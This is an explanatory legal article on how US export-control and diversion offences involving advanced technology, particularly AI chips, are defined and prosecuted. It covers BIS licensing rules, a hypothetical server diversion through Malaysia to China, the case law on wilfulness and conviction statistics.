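# Prosecution of export and diversion offences for advanced technology

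## What are export and diversion offences?

Export and diversion offences are crimes of sending restricted goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission, or of steering them to a different buyer, place or use from the one declared or permitted. The underlying law is mostly licensing law, under which a government lists sensitive items, requires exporters to get a licence before sending them to certain countries or customers, and punishes people who evade the requirement. Many of the listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. An advanced chip can run an online shop's recommendations or help design a weapon, and examining the chip doesn't show which it will do. The rules therefore have to depend on who is buying and why, which causes much of the difficulty in prosecuting these offences.

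### Lists, licences and end users

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations. Those rules include the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive type of item a classification number. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on that classification, the destination, the end user (the person or organisation that will finally use the item) and the intended use. Many sales don't need one. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, an item can be subject to them without needing a licence.

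The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 142 of them in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that fiscal year. A listed company can get around the restriction by buying through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would cover any firm at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the rule within two months because of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to the list of later notices attached to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

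Diversion means sending a controlled item to a different buyer, place or use from the one declared or permitted. It often involves transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their destination. Transshipment is lawful in itself and a large part of ordinary trade, but it also lets a smuggler put a legitimate-looking address on the paperwork. To address this, US rules treat a shipment that will pass through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination.

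### What counts as an export

*Part 734* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner". A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Any of these can require a US licence, even when no American takes part. US jurisdiction covers everything physically in the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and advanced chips that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or equipment.

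Technical knowledge can be exported without shipping any object. The University of Pittsburgh's guidance for researchers lists email, telephone discussions and posting on the internet among the ways to export. Export controls cover emailed designs as well as physical goods because a country that controlled a machine but not its blueprints would only delay the buyer in making its own.

The same reasoning underlies the deemed export, which takes place entirely inside the United States. An American company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in its own laboratory has, in law, exported it to that employee's country. A conversation or a look at a screen is enough. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent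 residents or people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees. The regulations also exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, whoever receives them.

### The controls on AI chips

US controls on AI chips, which targeted China, began on 7 October 2022 with a rule on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later revised that rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Over the next few years, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese customers used some of those chips over the internet, and some probably went on to China. In October 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to chips meant for companies headquartered in China or Macau, wherever the chips were going.

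Policy has since both loosened and tightened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and for some model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, then loosened the rules for the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. This made H200 sales possible, subject to outside testing, a ban on military use and a cap at half the volume sold to American customers, as The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reported. Singh, in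 *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, described the newer Blackwell generation as still barred from China in November 2026.

The current rules are based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It also added five countries with a high risk of diversion to the roughly 40 that already needed licences, a count from Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

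| Destination or customer for advanced AI chips | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China and Macau | Needs a licence; case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, Blackwell barred |
| Companies anywhere with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Needs a licence |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | Needs a licence, except for companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the seller files reports |
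| United Arab Emirates | Usually needs a licence, with a presumption of approval |
| Data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries | Needs a licence |

### One server, from California to China

Suppose a Malaysian company orders a server with eight Blackwell-generation Nvidia B300 chips from a seller in California in December 2026. Six months later, the server is running in a data centre in China. Several people have handled it by then, and some of them may not be guilty of any offence.

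The seller needed a licence to ship to Malaysia unless the buyer belonged to an American group. A year earlier, the destination alone would not have made a licence necessary. If the seller applied for a licence, passed on the buyer's signed promise to keep the server in Malaysia and honestly believed it, the seller may be innocent, but the buyer has made a false statement. If the seller knew the server was going to China, the Malaysian licence does not cover the shipment, because in law it was an export to China from the moment it left California. The seller may then be guilty of unlicensed export, false statements and conspiracy.

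Sellers often fall between these two cases. They may notice that the buyer is a three-month-old company with no data centre, but ask no questions. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking is a poor defence. Even a careless seller can be fined. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) has pointed out that administrative penalties do not require wilful intent, so it can impose them in far more situations than prosecutors can bring criminal cases. Criminal conviction requires that the person acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

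The seller still has duties after shipment. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, which lists the violations, anyone who made a statement to support an export must correct it on learning that the facts have changed. Part 764 also forbids servicing an item while knowing that it was exported illegally. A seller who acted honestly at the time of sale could therefore commit a violation months later by repairing a server after learning that it had been illegally exported.

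*Part 764* lists transporting, forwarding and financing among the acts that are prohibited when a person knows of a violation. A freight company that swaps the labels on a crate at the port has helped to break the law, and so has a bank that finances the deal knowing the plan. A company that simply carries a sealed crate to the address on the label has probably done nothing wrong.

The Malaysian buyer committed the central act, an unlicensed re-export, and may have broken American law without entering the United States. Malaysian law may also apply, and complying with either country's law does not excuse breaking the other's. If the buyer first sold the server to a second Malaysian firm, that sale was an in-country transfer and may also have needed a licence. The second firm might be a front for the Chinese customer, or it might also have been deceived by the same false papers.

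Finally, the managers of the Chinese data centre may have broken US law by buying or using the server knowing that it had been exported illegally, though an American prosecutor has little prospect of arresting them unless they travel abroad. The technician who plugged it in may not have known about the illegal export.

### From warning letter to prosecution

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its own investigators, in the Office of Export Enforcement. BIS acknowledges in its penalty guidance that many of the apparent violations they see are careless mistakes or good-faith misreadings of the rules. These cases often end with no action or a warning letter, which describes the apparent violation and urges the recipient to comply. The letter carries no fine and is not a final finding that anyone broke the law. BIS sent 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025.

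An administrative penalty is the next step up. BIS begins a formal case with a charging letter and can impose a fine for each violation, without a jury or a criminal conviction. It completed 53 administrative actions in fiscal 2025, worth about $108 million. In less serious cases, it can ask for staff training and better procedures instead of a fine.

Losing export privileges can do more harm than a fine. A denial order can bar a person or company from exporting or receiving American items, which may force a firm that sells American servers to close. BIS can issue a temporary, renewable order of up to 180 days to prevent a violation it believes is imminent. It can also deny export privileges for up to ten years to someone convicted in court, and it issued 29 such orders in fiscal 2025. An Entity List designation can have a similar effect on a foreign company, but it is based on a judgement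 about risk and does not require proof of a crime.

Many administrative cases end in settlements, which can include any of these measures along with outside audits. Settlement ranks high on the scale only because the largest fines are imposed this way. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments from its Korean operation. The penalty was the statutory maximum, twice the value of the transactions, and the settlement involved no criminal conviction.

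Prosecution is the most severe response. BIS cannot prosecute, so it refers cases to the Department of Justice. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $1 million. Criminal and administrative cases can run at the same time. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, both pleaded guilty and settled with BIS in 2025, for a combined $140 million.

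### The stages of a criminal case

Most cases start with a discrepancy. In the server example, an American official might visit the Malaysian address and find an empty room. BIS carried out 1,840 such end-use checks in fiscal 2025, all but 54 after the goods had shipped. Other cases begin with a tip, a suspicious shipment at a port, or a company that reports itself. Self-reporting counts in the company's favour when BIS sets an administrative penalty, but it does not prevent a referral to prosecutors.

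During an investigation, officials only suspect an offence and are still gathering evidence. Many investigations end without a charge, and the public may never hear of them. If prosecutors think the evidence is strong enough, they normally present it to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to issue an indictment. An indictment is a charge, a formal accusation that the prosecution still has to prove. A charge can go untried for years if the defendant is abroad and no country hands them over.

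A defendant can plead guilty or go to trial. Defendants who plead guilty admit the offence, often to fewer charges than the indictment contained. Once the judge accepts the plea, the defendant is convicted, just as if a jury had found them guilty. The judge passes sentence later, often after several months.

Official announcements can blur these stages. The BIS annual report lists the prosecution of three people over servers made by Super Micro among the landmark cases that the agency has "concluded", although the case had only reached indictment at that point. The report also gives 162 indictments for calendar year 2025 and 65 convicted individuals and companies for the fiscal year that ended in September. These figures do not give a conviction rate, because the periods differ and many of the people convicted in one year were charged in an earlier one.

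### Export-control, general and dedicated offences

An export-control offence is the crime of breaking export control law. The main US offence, in ECRA, applies to items as varied as AI chips, toxins and aircraft parts, and the prosecution has to show that the rules covered the item or the transaction. US law does not need a separate crime of diversion because *Part 764* already covers it by banning unlicensed transfers, false statements and evasion.

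A general offence is a crime that need not involve licensing, such as smuggling, fraud, forgery or money laundering. Prosecutors can charge it for the same conduct as an export offence, either instead of the export charge or alongside it. The annual report's list of convictions includes both kinds of case. Stanislav Romanyuk received 33 months in prison for a money laundering conspiracy in a case about sending a jig grinder, a precision machine tool, to Russia. Yuksel Senbol was convicted of fraud and money laundering as well as export violations in a case about US Air Force technical data. The list also includes a man convicted of conspiring to distribute heroin and fentanyl, in a case that involved drones going to Mexico. BIS describes all 65 as convictions "for export violations", so using that total to measure how often prosecutions for the export-control offence succeed would overstate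 their success.

A dedicated offence is a crime written for one named technology, such as a specific crime of smuggling AI chips or sending model weights to a foreign government. The chip rules of 2022 to 2026 changed which items and customers need a licence but created no dedicated offence. Someone who wilfully breaks them commits the same ECRA offence as someone who wilfully ships a restricted machine tool without a licence. Prosecutors could already charge the guilty people in the server example with export-control offences, and probably with general ones. A dedicated offence would add something only if it covered conduct that existing laws miss, made the case easier to prove, or changed the likely sentence enough to matter.

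## What must a US prosecutor prove?

On an ordinary charge of unlicensed export, the prosecution must prove four facts, called elements, beyond reasonable doubt: the defendant sent the item abroad, or tried or agreed to; the rules required a licence for that item, destination and customer; nobody had obtained one; and the defendant acted wilfully. Shipping papers and licensing records usually settle the first and third. Most of the appeals that have shaped this area of law concern the defendant's state of mind, and a smaller number concern whether the rules covered the item.

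### The offences and their maximum penalties

Prosecutors can choose from three export-control statutes and a longer list of general offences.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use export violation, ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4819) | Wilful breach of the dual-use export rules, or a wilful attempt or conspiracy to breach them | 20 years and $1 million |
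| Emergency powers violation (50 U.S.C. 1705) | Wilful breach of sanctions or another order under the act, or a wilful attempt or conspiracy | 20 years and $1 million |
| Arms export violation (22 U.S.C. 2778) | Wilful export of a listed military item without a licence, or a wilful false statement in a licence application | 20 years and $1 million |
| Smuggling from the United States (18 U.S.C. 554) | Fraudulently or knowingly sending goods out contrary to any US law, or knowingly helping beforehand | 10 years |
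| False export filing (13 U.S.C. 305) | Knowingly filing false export information, or knowingly failing to file | 5 years and $10,000 per violation |
| Conspiracy (18 U.S.C. 371) | An agreement to commit a federal crime or defraud the government, and a step towards it by one member | 5 years |
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | A knowing and wilful lie, or concealment, about something material to a federal agency's work | 5 years |
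| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | A scheme to get money or property by material lies, using interstate or international communications | 20 years |
| Money laundering (18 U.S.C. 1956) | Disguising the proceeds of a listed crime, or moving money across the US border to promote one | 20 years, and $500,000 or twice the sum involved |
| Obstruction (18 U.S.C. 1519, among others) | Destroying or falsifying records to impede a federal investigation | 20 years |

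Where the table gives no fine, the general federal ceiling for an individual is $250,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime.

The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* makes any wilful breach of the dual-use export regulations a crime under ECRA. Those liable can include the helpers in the server example, such as a bank that finances the deal, and anyone who alters a licence. A convicted defendant also forfeits the goods, any property used in the offence and the gross proceeds, without deducting what they paid for the chips.

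The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict trade in response to a foreign threat, and it is the basis of the embargo on Iran. It also appears in many older dual-use cases, because the previous export statute had lapsed for most of the years between 1994 and 2018 and presidents used IEEPA's emergency powers to keep the regulations in force. IEEPA's criminal clause is nearly identical to ECRA's, but since April 2024 prosecutors have had ten years to bring an IEEPA charge, under the U.S. Code's *§ 1705. Penalties*. ECRA's penalty section sets no time limit, so the general federal limit of five years applies. A chip diversion that stays hidden for six years may therefore be too old to charge under ECRA.

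The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) covers military items on the US Munitions List, which need a State Department licence. Commercial AI chips are not on that list, but most of the important rulings on wilfulness come from AECA cases.

### Why prosecutors combine charges

Prosecutors usually charge several offences together because each has elements that the others lack, so one charge may survive if another fails. One example is the case of Zhen Zhou Wu, who ran Chitron, a company in Shenzhen that supplied military and industrial electronics to Chinese customers. His former wife, Yufeng Wei, ran its purchasing office in Massachusetts, which bought parts from American suppliers, shipped them through Hong Kong and wrote on the export declarations that they needed no licence. According to the First Circuit's *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013), the company never applied for a licence for any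 part.

A jury convicted Wu on 17 counts. Two were for exporting phase shifters, small chips used in radar, which prosecutors said were on the Munitions List. Twelve were for exporting electronic converters on the Commerce Control List. Of the other three, one was for conspiracy to break both sets of rules and two were for false export declarations. On appeal, the First Circuit threw out the two phase-shifter counts because of a mistake in the jury instructions and upheld the other 15. The declaration counts depended on what Wu and Wei had written about the destination, so prosecutors needed no expert evidence about what a phase shifter is for. Wu still went to prison, and the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced Illegally Exporting Military Electronics Components* lists several Chinese military organisations among his customers.

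Some general offences also have a mental element that is easier to prove. The smuggling offence in the U.S. Code's *§ 554. Smuggling goods from the United States* applies to exports "contrary to any law or regulation" and requires the defendant to have acted "fraudulently or knowingly", without using the word "willfully". It also covers people who buy, hide or move the goods before they leave, if they know that someone intends to export them illegally. Its maximum sentence is half as long as ECRA's.

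A false filing is even simpler to prove, because the prosecution does not have to show that the goods needed a licence. Exporters report most significant shipments through a government database, the Automated Export System, and the U.S. Code's *Title 13* punishes anyone who knowingly enters false information there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *False or fraudulent reporting on or misuse of the Automated Export System* (2018) expressly includes agents and carriers, such as the freight companies that often file on an exporter's behalf.

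Wire fraud requires a victim who stood to lose money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a government licence is not property while the government still holds it, so lying to BIS to get an export licence is not wire fraud by itself. Lying to the manufacturer may be wire fraud, however. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the court held that someone who wins a contract through material lies can be guilty even without meaning to cause the other side a financial loss. That fits a smuggler who pays full price for servers but lies about where they are going.

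A person commits money laundering by sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes, including smuggling and IEEPA or AECA violations, even if the money came from lawful business. A wire transfer from Hong Kong to pay for smuggled chips could qualify. Deleting messages to mislead investigators is a separate crime, so an obstruction charge can succeed even if the prosecution fails to prove the export offence.

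Extra charges do not help when they all rest on the same weak evidence. Pheerayuth Burden ran a freight business that sent gun parts from the United States to Thailand, and a jury convicted him of an AECA offence, conspiracy to commit it and conspiracy to launder money. The main witness was a Thai customer who had already pleaded guilty. The government deported this witness before trial and played the jury a video of earlier testimony. In *United States v. Burden* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that officials should first have made reasonable efforts to keep the witness available, and it set aside every conviction. Diversion cases often depend on foreign witnesses, so the same problem could easily arise in chip cases.

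### Deals that never shipped

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, whether or not the plan works. The general conspiracy statute also requires one member to take some step towards carrying it out, which can be as small as sending an email. ECRA and IEEPA have their own conspiracy offences, which carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with five under the general statute. An attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, such as handing a crate to a shipper.

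Conspiracy and attempt charges let investigators act before the goods leave. The Ninth Circuit upheld Zhi Yong Guo's conviction for conspiring and attempting to export ten thermal imaging cameras without a licence. In such a case, the prosecution does not have to trace the goods to a laboratory or data centre in China. This suits undercover work, which Congress provided for in ECRA by letting BIS agents buy goods and set up companies for a sting. A conspiracy requires at least two people who intend to go through with the deal, so a defendant who deals only with an undercover agent can be guilty of attempt but not conspiracy.

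In *United States v. Brian Bishop* (2014), the Fourth Circuit upheld a State Department employee's conviction for attempting to export ammunition. Bishop, who worked at the American embassy in Jordan, had packed nearly 10,000 rounds among the household goods that the department was shipping out, and had signed an inventory that described the boxes as weights. The ammunition got no further than a warehouse in Virginia. The maximum sentence was 20 years in prison, but Bishop received two years of probation, with six months of home confinement and a $25,000 fine.

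An agreement can itself be the completed offence. Seyed Mousavi, a businessman in California, signed a contract with a Kuwaiti company to help it win a mobile phone licence and set up a bank in Iran. He argued that promising future services to a company outside Iran broke no rule. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010) because the embargo regulations covered any transaction related to supplying services to Iran, directly or indirectly. Since the ruling depended on the wording of those regulations, it would not automatically apply to a contract for chips, where prosecutors would more naturally charge attempt or conspiracy.

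### What "wilfully" means

For most federal crimes, the prosecution only has to prove that the defendant knew the relevant facts. A person who knowingly carries heroin is guilty even if they don't know that heroin is illegal. Congress added the word "willfully" to the export statutes to require more than this, and courts have spent decades deciding what else prosecutors must prove.

The leading case is *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan used other people to buy pistols in Ohio and resold them on the street in New York without a dealer's licence. He knew this was illegal, but the prosecution had not proved that he knew about the federal licensing requirement. The Supreme Court held that this proof was unnecessary. In the ordinary criminal sense, a person acts wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful.

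The court had set a higher standard in two earlier cases, requiring that the defendant know of the particular legal duty. *Cheek v. United States* (1991) was about income tax, and *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) was about splitting up cash transactions to avoid a bank's reporting duty. The court explained in *Bryan* that these laws were highly technical and could catch people whose conduct seemed innocent. Export defendants have since argued that export law should be treated like tax law, but the regional appeals courts, known as circuits, have mostly rejected that argument.

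John Roth was a professor at the University of Tennessee who worked on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma devices. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to project data or equipment, and took project reports on a trip to China after the university's export control officer had told him not to. Roth wanted the jury to acquit unless he had known that the data was on the Munitions List. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011), the judges held that he only had to know that what he was doing was unlawful. They reasoned that people do not export military technology by accident in the way that they get their taxes wrong. (The case is also a precedent for charging people over data, which matters for model weights.)

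Bishop made a narrower argument. His shipment mixed ammunition that was on the Munitions List with some that was not, and he argued that only someone who had studied the list could have known which part was illegal to export. The Fourth Circuit replied that if Bishop believed it was illegal to ship any of the ammunition, he also believed it about the listed rounds, and was right about those. Mousavi made the comparison with tax law directly. The Ninth Circuit answered that even the stricter cases required knowledge of a legal duty, not of a specific provision, so the prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the licensing scheme.

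*Burden* is the most careful of these rulings, and the most useful to a defendant. Burden had hidden gun parts among other goods and falsified customs forms, but he told agents he did this to fool Thai customs and avoid Thai tax. There was also evidence that he thought parts for toy guns were legal to ship, and he had once written to his customer, "Stop sending them to me absolutely!" The trial judge had told the jury to decide whether he knew that "the conduct" was unlawful. The D.C. Circuit worried that jurors might have convicted him for knowingly breaking Thai law. It advised that the judge at a retrial should make clear that Burden had to know it was illegal to export those items from the United States without a licence. He did not have to know that they were on the list.

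Some circuits have disagreed. Older Fifth Circuit law required the defendant to know that the items were on the Munitions List, and the Seventh Circuit took a similar view as late as 2015. The D.C. Circuit gave both rulings little weight, because the Fifth Circuit's came before *Bryan* and the Seventh Circuit's did not discuss it. Courts have since moved towards the less demanding standard. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Hajavi* (2025), the defendant appealed his convictions for breaking the Iran embargo over goods sent to the United Arab Emirates. According to Casemine's *Clarifying Willfulness under the IEEPA*, he wanted the jury to decide whether he was specifically aware of the regulations, but the court upheld an instruction that he had to know his conduct was unlawful.

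The detailed appeal rulings on wilfulness concern these older statutes, and ECRA is still new. Its criminal clause copies the wording of IEEPA's, so *Mousavi* and *Hajavi* are the closest guides. A chip smuggler could argue that the AI chip rules are as technical as tax law, since the government has changed them almost every year since 2022 and they depend on performance figures that few people could calculate. Even if a court agreed, *Mousavi* suggests that the prosecution would only have to prove that the smuggler knew of the duty not to send these chips to China without permission. The frequent changes matter more for a defence of good faith. Roth's jury heard that a good-faith belief that an export is legal rules out wilfulness. A trader who read in 2026 that the government now allowed H200 sales to China, and honestly took this to mean that nobody needed a licence, would have made a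 mistake of law that defeats the charge.

### How prosecutors prove what a defendant knew

Few defendants admit in writing that they know an export is illegal, but their emails often come close. Wei told Wu in 1997 that a delivery company had said a part needed a licence. When a supplier refused to sell to Wei after hearing about a customer in China, she concluded that the lesson was to give suppliers less information. Wu later told an employee that the key was to avoid giving details of the end user. In 2007, another employee proposed a plan to comply with the export laws. Wu called it an overreaction and, according to that employee, added, "I'm not afraid to go to jail. Are you?"

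Without such emails, a jury can infer knowledge from the defendant's background. Mousavi had grown up in Iran, did business there and arranged pilgrims' travel through other countries because there were no direct flights. The Ninth Circuit accepted this as evidence that he knew about the embargo. This evidence is weaker than what the jury had in Wu's case, because someone can know that an embargo exists without knowing that a consulting contract with a Kuwaiti firm breaks it.

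Criminal export cases nearly always rely on mislabelling to prove intent, according to Export Law Blog, which called the evidence against Bishop "pretty sketchy". Part of that evidence was his training on State Department rules against shipping ammunition, and breaking an employer's rules is not necessarily a crime. The criticism has some force, but Bishop had also told the movers' surveyor that he was shipping weights. A chip smuggler's equivalent would be a declaration that describes AI servers as something cheaper and less sensitive.

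### Wilful blindness and strict liability

Courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. A salesman who never wondered about the buyer was not wilfully blind, even if the warning signs seem obvious afterwards.

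"Knowledge" in the export regulations is a little broader, because officials can treat conscious disregard of known facts, as well as deliberate avoidance, as evidence that a person was aware of a high probability that something was true. But this is knowledge of facts, such as a server's destination. A criminal conviction also requires wilfulness, meaning that the defendant knew the export was unlawful.

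BIS can impose many administrative penalties without proving any state of mind, a standard called strict liability. ECRA allows a civil fine of $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An exporter who sincerely but wrongly classified a chip as uncontrolled can still have to pay. Some violations, such as servicing an illegally exported item, do require proof of knowledge. BIS brings its case before an administrative judge and has to prove it only on the balance of probabilities.

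The Treasury's sanctions office, which enforces the Iran embargo, has successfully used another low standard. It penalised Epsilon, an American company, for sales to Asra, a foreign distributor that resold goods in Iran. Hughes Hubbard's *D.C. Circuit Affirms OFAC's Broad Enforcement Authority on Exports to Iran* explains that the court accepted liability where the exporter had "reason to know" that the goods were intended for Iran, even without proof that they arrived. An exporter has "reason to know" if a sensible person would have realised it from the facts, which would not be enough to prove a criminal charge.

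### Whether the rules covered the item

The prosecution must prove that an item was on a control list, but not that the defendant knew it was. This can be difficult with the Munitions List, because it describes types of equipment and seldom names products. The list covered the phase shifters in Wu's case only if they were specifically designed or modified for certain military electronics and were not in normal commercial use.

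When Wu exported them in 2006, the State Department had not officially decided whether those models were on the list. It later decided that they were. The First Circuit vacated the two counts because the trial judge had not let the jury decide this question, and a jury must decide every element of a crime. In the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*, Congress barred courts from reviewing the government's decision to put a type of item on the list. But the jury still decides whether a particular item fits the description, after hearing expert witnesses from both sides.

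Wu and Wei also argued that the description was too vague for anyone to follow. The First Circuit rejected this because the two ran a large business that sought out military customers, and they could have asked the State Department for a ruling before shipping. A post on Federal Tax Crimes (2013), a law blog, objected that a finding of wilfulness does not cure a rule whose meaning was uncertain at the time. That seems a fair objection in a case where the officials themselves had disagreed. It matters less where the exporter has lied about the destination, since people rarely do that with goods they think are unrestricted.

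It should usually be easier to prove that an AI chip is controlled, because the Commerce Control List sets numerical thresholds. Under the October 2023 chip rule, the main test multiplies a chip's processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of roughly 15,800. A prosecutor could prove that with the manufacturer's data sheet and an engineer's testimony. It is harder to prove what is inside a server that has gone to China and can't be found, and the prosecution may have to rely on invoices and serial numbers.

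In cases involving technical data, it also matters whether the data was already public, because the controls exclude published information. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), a case about sending technical documents to China, the Ninth Circuit approved jury instructions that required the government to prove the documents were not already public.

### Conduct outside the United States

The Malaysian buyer in the server example can break ECRA from abroad by lying to the seller, as well as by re-exporting without a licence. The law also covers anyone who causes a violation, so a buyer who lies to an honest seller in California has caused the seller to make an illegal export. According to an opinion by Judge Pillard, Arsalan Shemirani pleaded guilty in an earlier case to a conspiracy that sent American electronics to Iran through Canada and Hong Kong.

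If an item was made abroad, the prosecution must also prove that US export controls apply to it. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, and some servers never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips made with American technology, but only if they are going to a destination or customer that the rule covers. A separate rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts by value, usually 25 per cent. The prosecution would most likely prove these facts through a witness from the chip's designer or manufacturer.

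The general offences have a narrower geographic reach than ECRA. The smuggling statute applies to goods sent from the United States, and American export filings are made only for shipments that leave the country. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China, neither a smuggling charge nor a charge based on export filings applies. Prosecutors would have to rely mainly on ECRA, which requires them to prove more.

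Wilfulness can also be harder to prove against a foreign reseller. Under the reasoning in *Burden*, the reseller would have to know that sending the server on to China without American permission was illegal, and knowing that the sale broke Malaysian customs law would not be enough. The obvious evidence is a signed form that refers to the US export regulations, which is one reason sellers ask for such forms.

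### Four people in one diversion

In the server example, suppose that an organiser in Hong Kong has a customer in China and recruits a broker in Kuala Lumpur who owns a small company. The broker orders the server through a salesman at the Californian manufacturer and signs a form promising to keep it in Malaysia. A freight forwarder in Los Angeles files the export information and ships the crate.

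The organiser is the easiest to convict, if the police can make an arrest. Messages telling the others never to mention China would show that the organiser knew about the restrictions, and setting up a front company usually suggests an intent to hide something. Prosecutors could charge the organiser with smuggling, causing an illegal export, conspiracy under ECRA, money laundering for the payments, and wire fraud for deceiving the manufacturer. If agents seized the crate at the port, prosecutors could still charge conspiracy, but they would charge an attempt instead of the completed offence.

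The broker signed a false statement if the server was always going to China. ECRA covers lies told to officials indirectly as well as directly, so it does not matter that the form went to the manufacturer. The broker might claim to have signed without reading, or to have believed the organiser. A broker who honestly expected the server to stay in Malaysia has committed no crime, even though the form was wrong. But if the form supported a licence application, the broker must correct it after learning something that would alert a reasonably prudent person. Failing to correct it through oversight could lead to a civil fine, and deliberately staying silent could be a crime.

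Suppose the organiser asks the freight forwarder for a false description and a low value, and the forwarder assumes the aim is to avoid Malaysian tax. Under *Burden*, an intent to help avoid that tax does not prove a wilful export violation. The forwarder has still committed a separate crime by knowingly filing false export information. A forwarder who knows that the server is bound for China, and that this is illegal, is guilty of the export offence along with the organiser.

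The salesman is the hardest case. He approved the order from a three-month-old company with no data centre, even though it had turned down free installation. If he gave these warning signs no thought, he committed no crime. US export law has no offence of negligent export, whereas EU sanctions law criminalises some seriously negligent exports of military and dual-use goods. His employer may still face an administrative penalty.

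It would be different if he had written to a colleague that the server was surely going to China and then cancelled a site visit to avoid finding out. That is close to a textbook example of wilful blindness, and it would count as knowing the destination. The prosecution would still have to prove he knew that such an export was illegal without a licence. Records of his compliance training would probably prove this, and better training may leave clearer evidence against an employee who ignores it.

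## How often do US export cases end in conviction?

BIS investigations led to between 36 and 67 criminal convictions a year from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2025, excluding 2024, for which the agency's annual review gives no total. (The US government's fiscal year runs from October to September.) The published figures omit cases that prosecutors declined, dropped or lost, so nobody outside the government can use them to calculate a conviction rate. The figures are also a poor guide to how often courts punish exports of advanced technology. Of the 63 defendants BIS named for fiscal 2025, 28 had dealt in guns, gun parts or ammunition, 11 in electronics, instruments, chip technology or technical data, and none in AI chips.

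### The yearly totals

The early figures below come from *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise* and *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, two summaries of Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The later figures come from BIS's own *FY 2022 Annual Report*, *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. A dash marks a figure that these sources do not give.

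| Fiscal year | Convictions | Months of prison imposed | Administrative actions | End-use checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 36 | 615 | 31 | 987 |
| 2021 | 50 | 1,118 | 57 | 1,030 |
| 2022 | 58 | 1,509 | 69 | 1,151 |
| 2023 | 67 | 1,779 | 147 | 1,509 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | over 1,440 (calendar year) |
| 2025 | 65 | 2,668 | 53 | 1,840 |

Convictions rose by 86 per cent between 2020 and 2023. The 2023 total was the highest since BIS began keeping track in fiscal 2010. There were fewer than 36 convictions in each year from 2015 to 2018.

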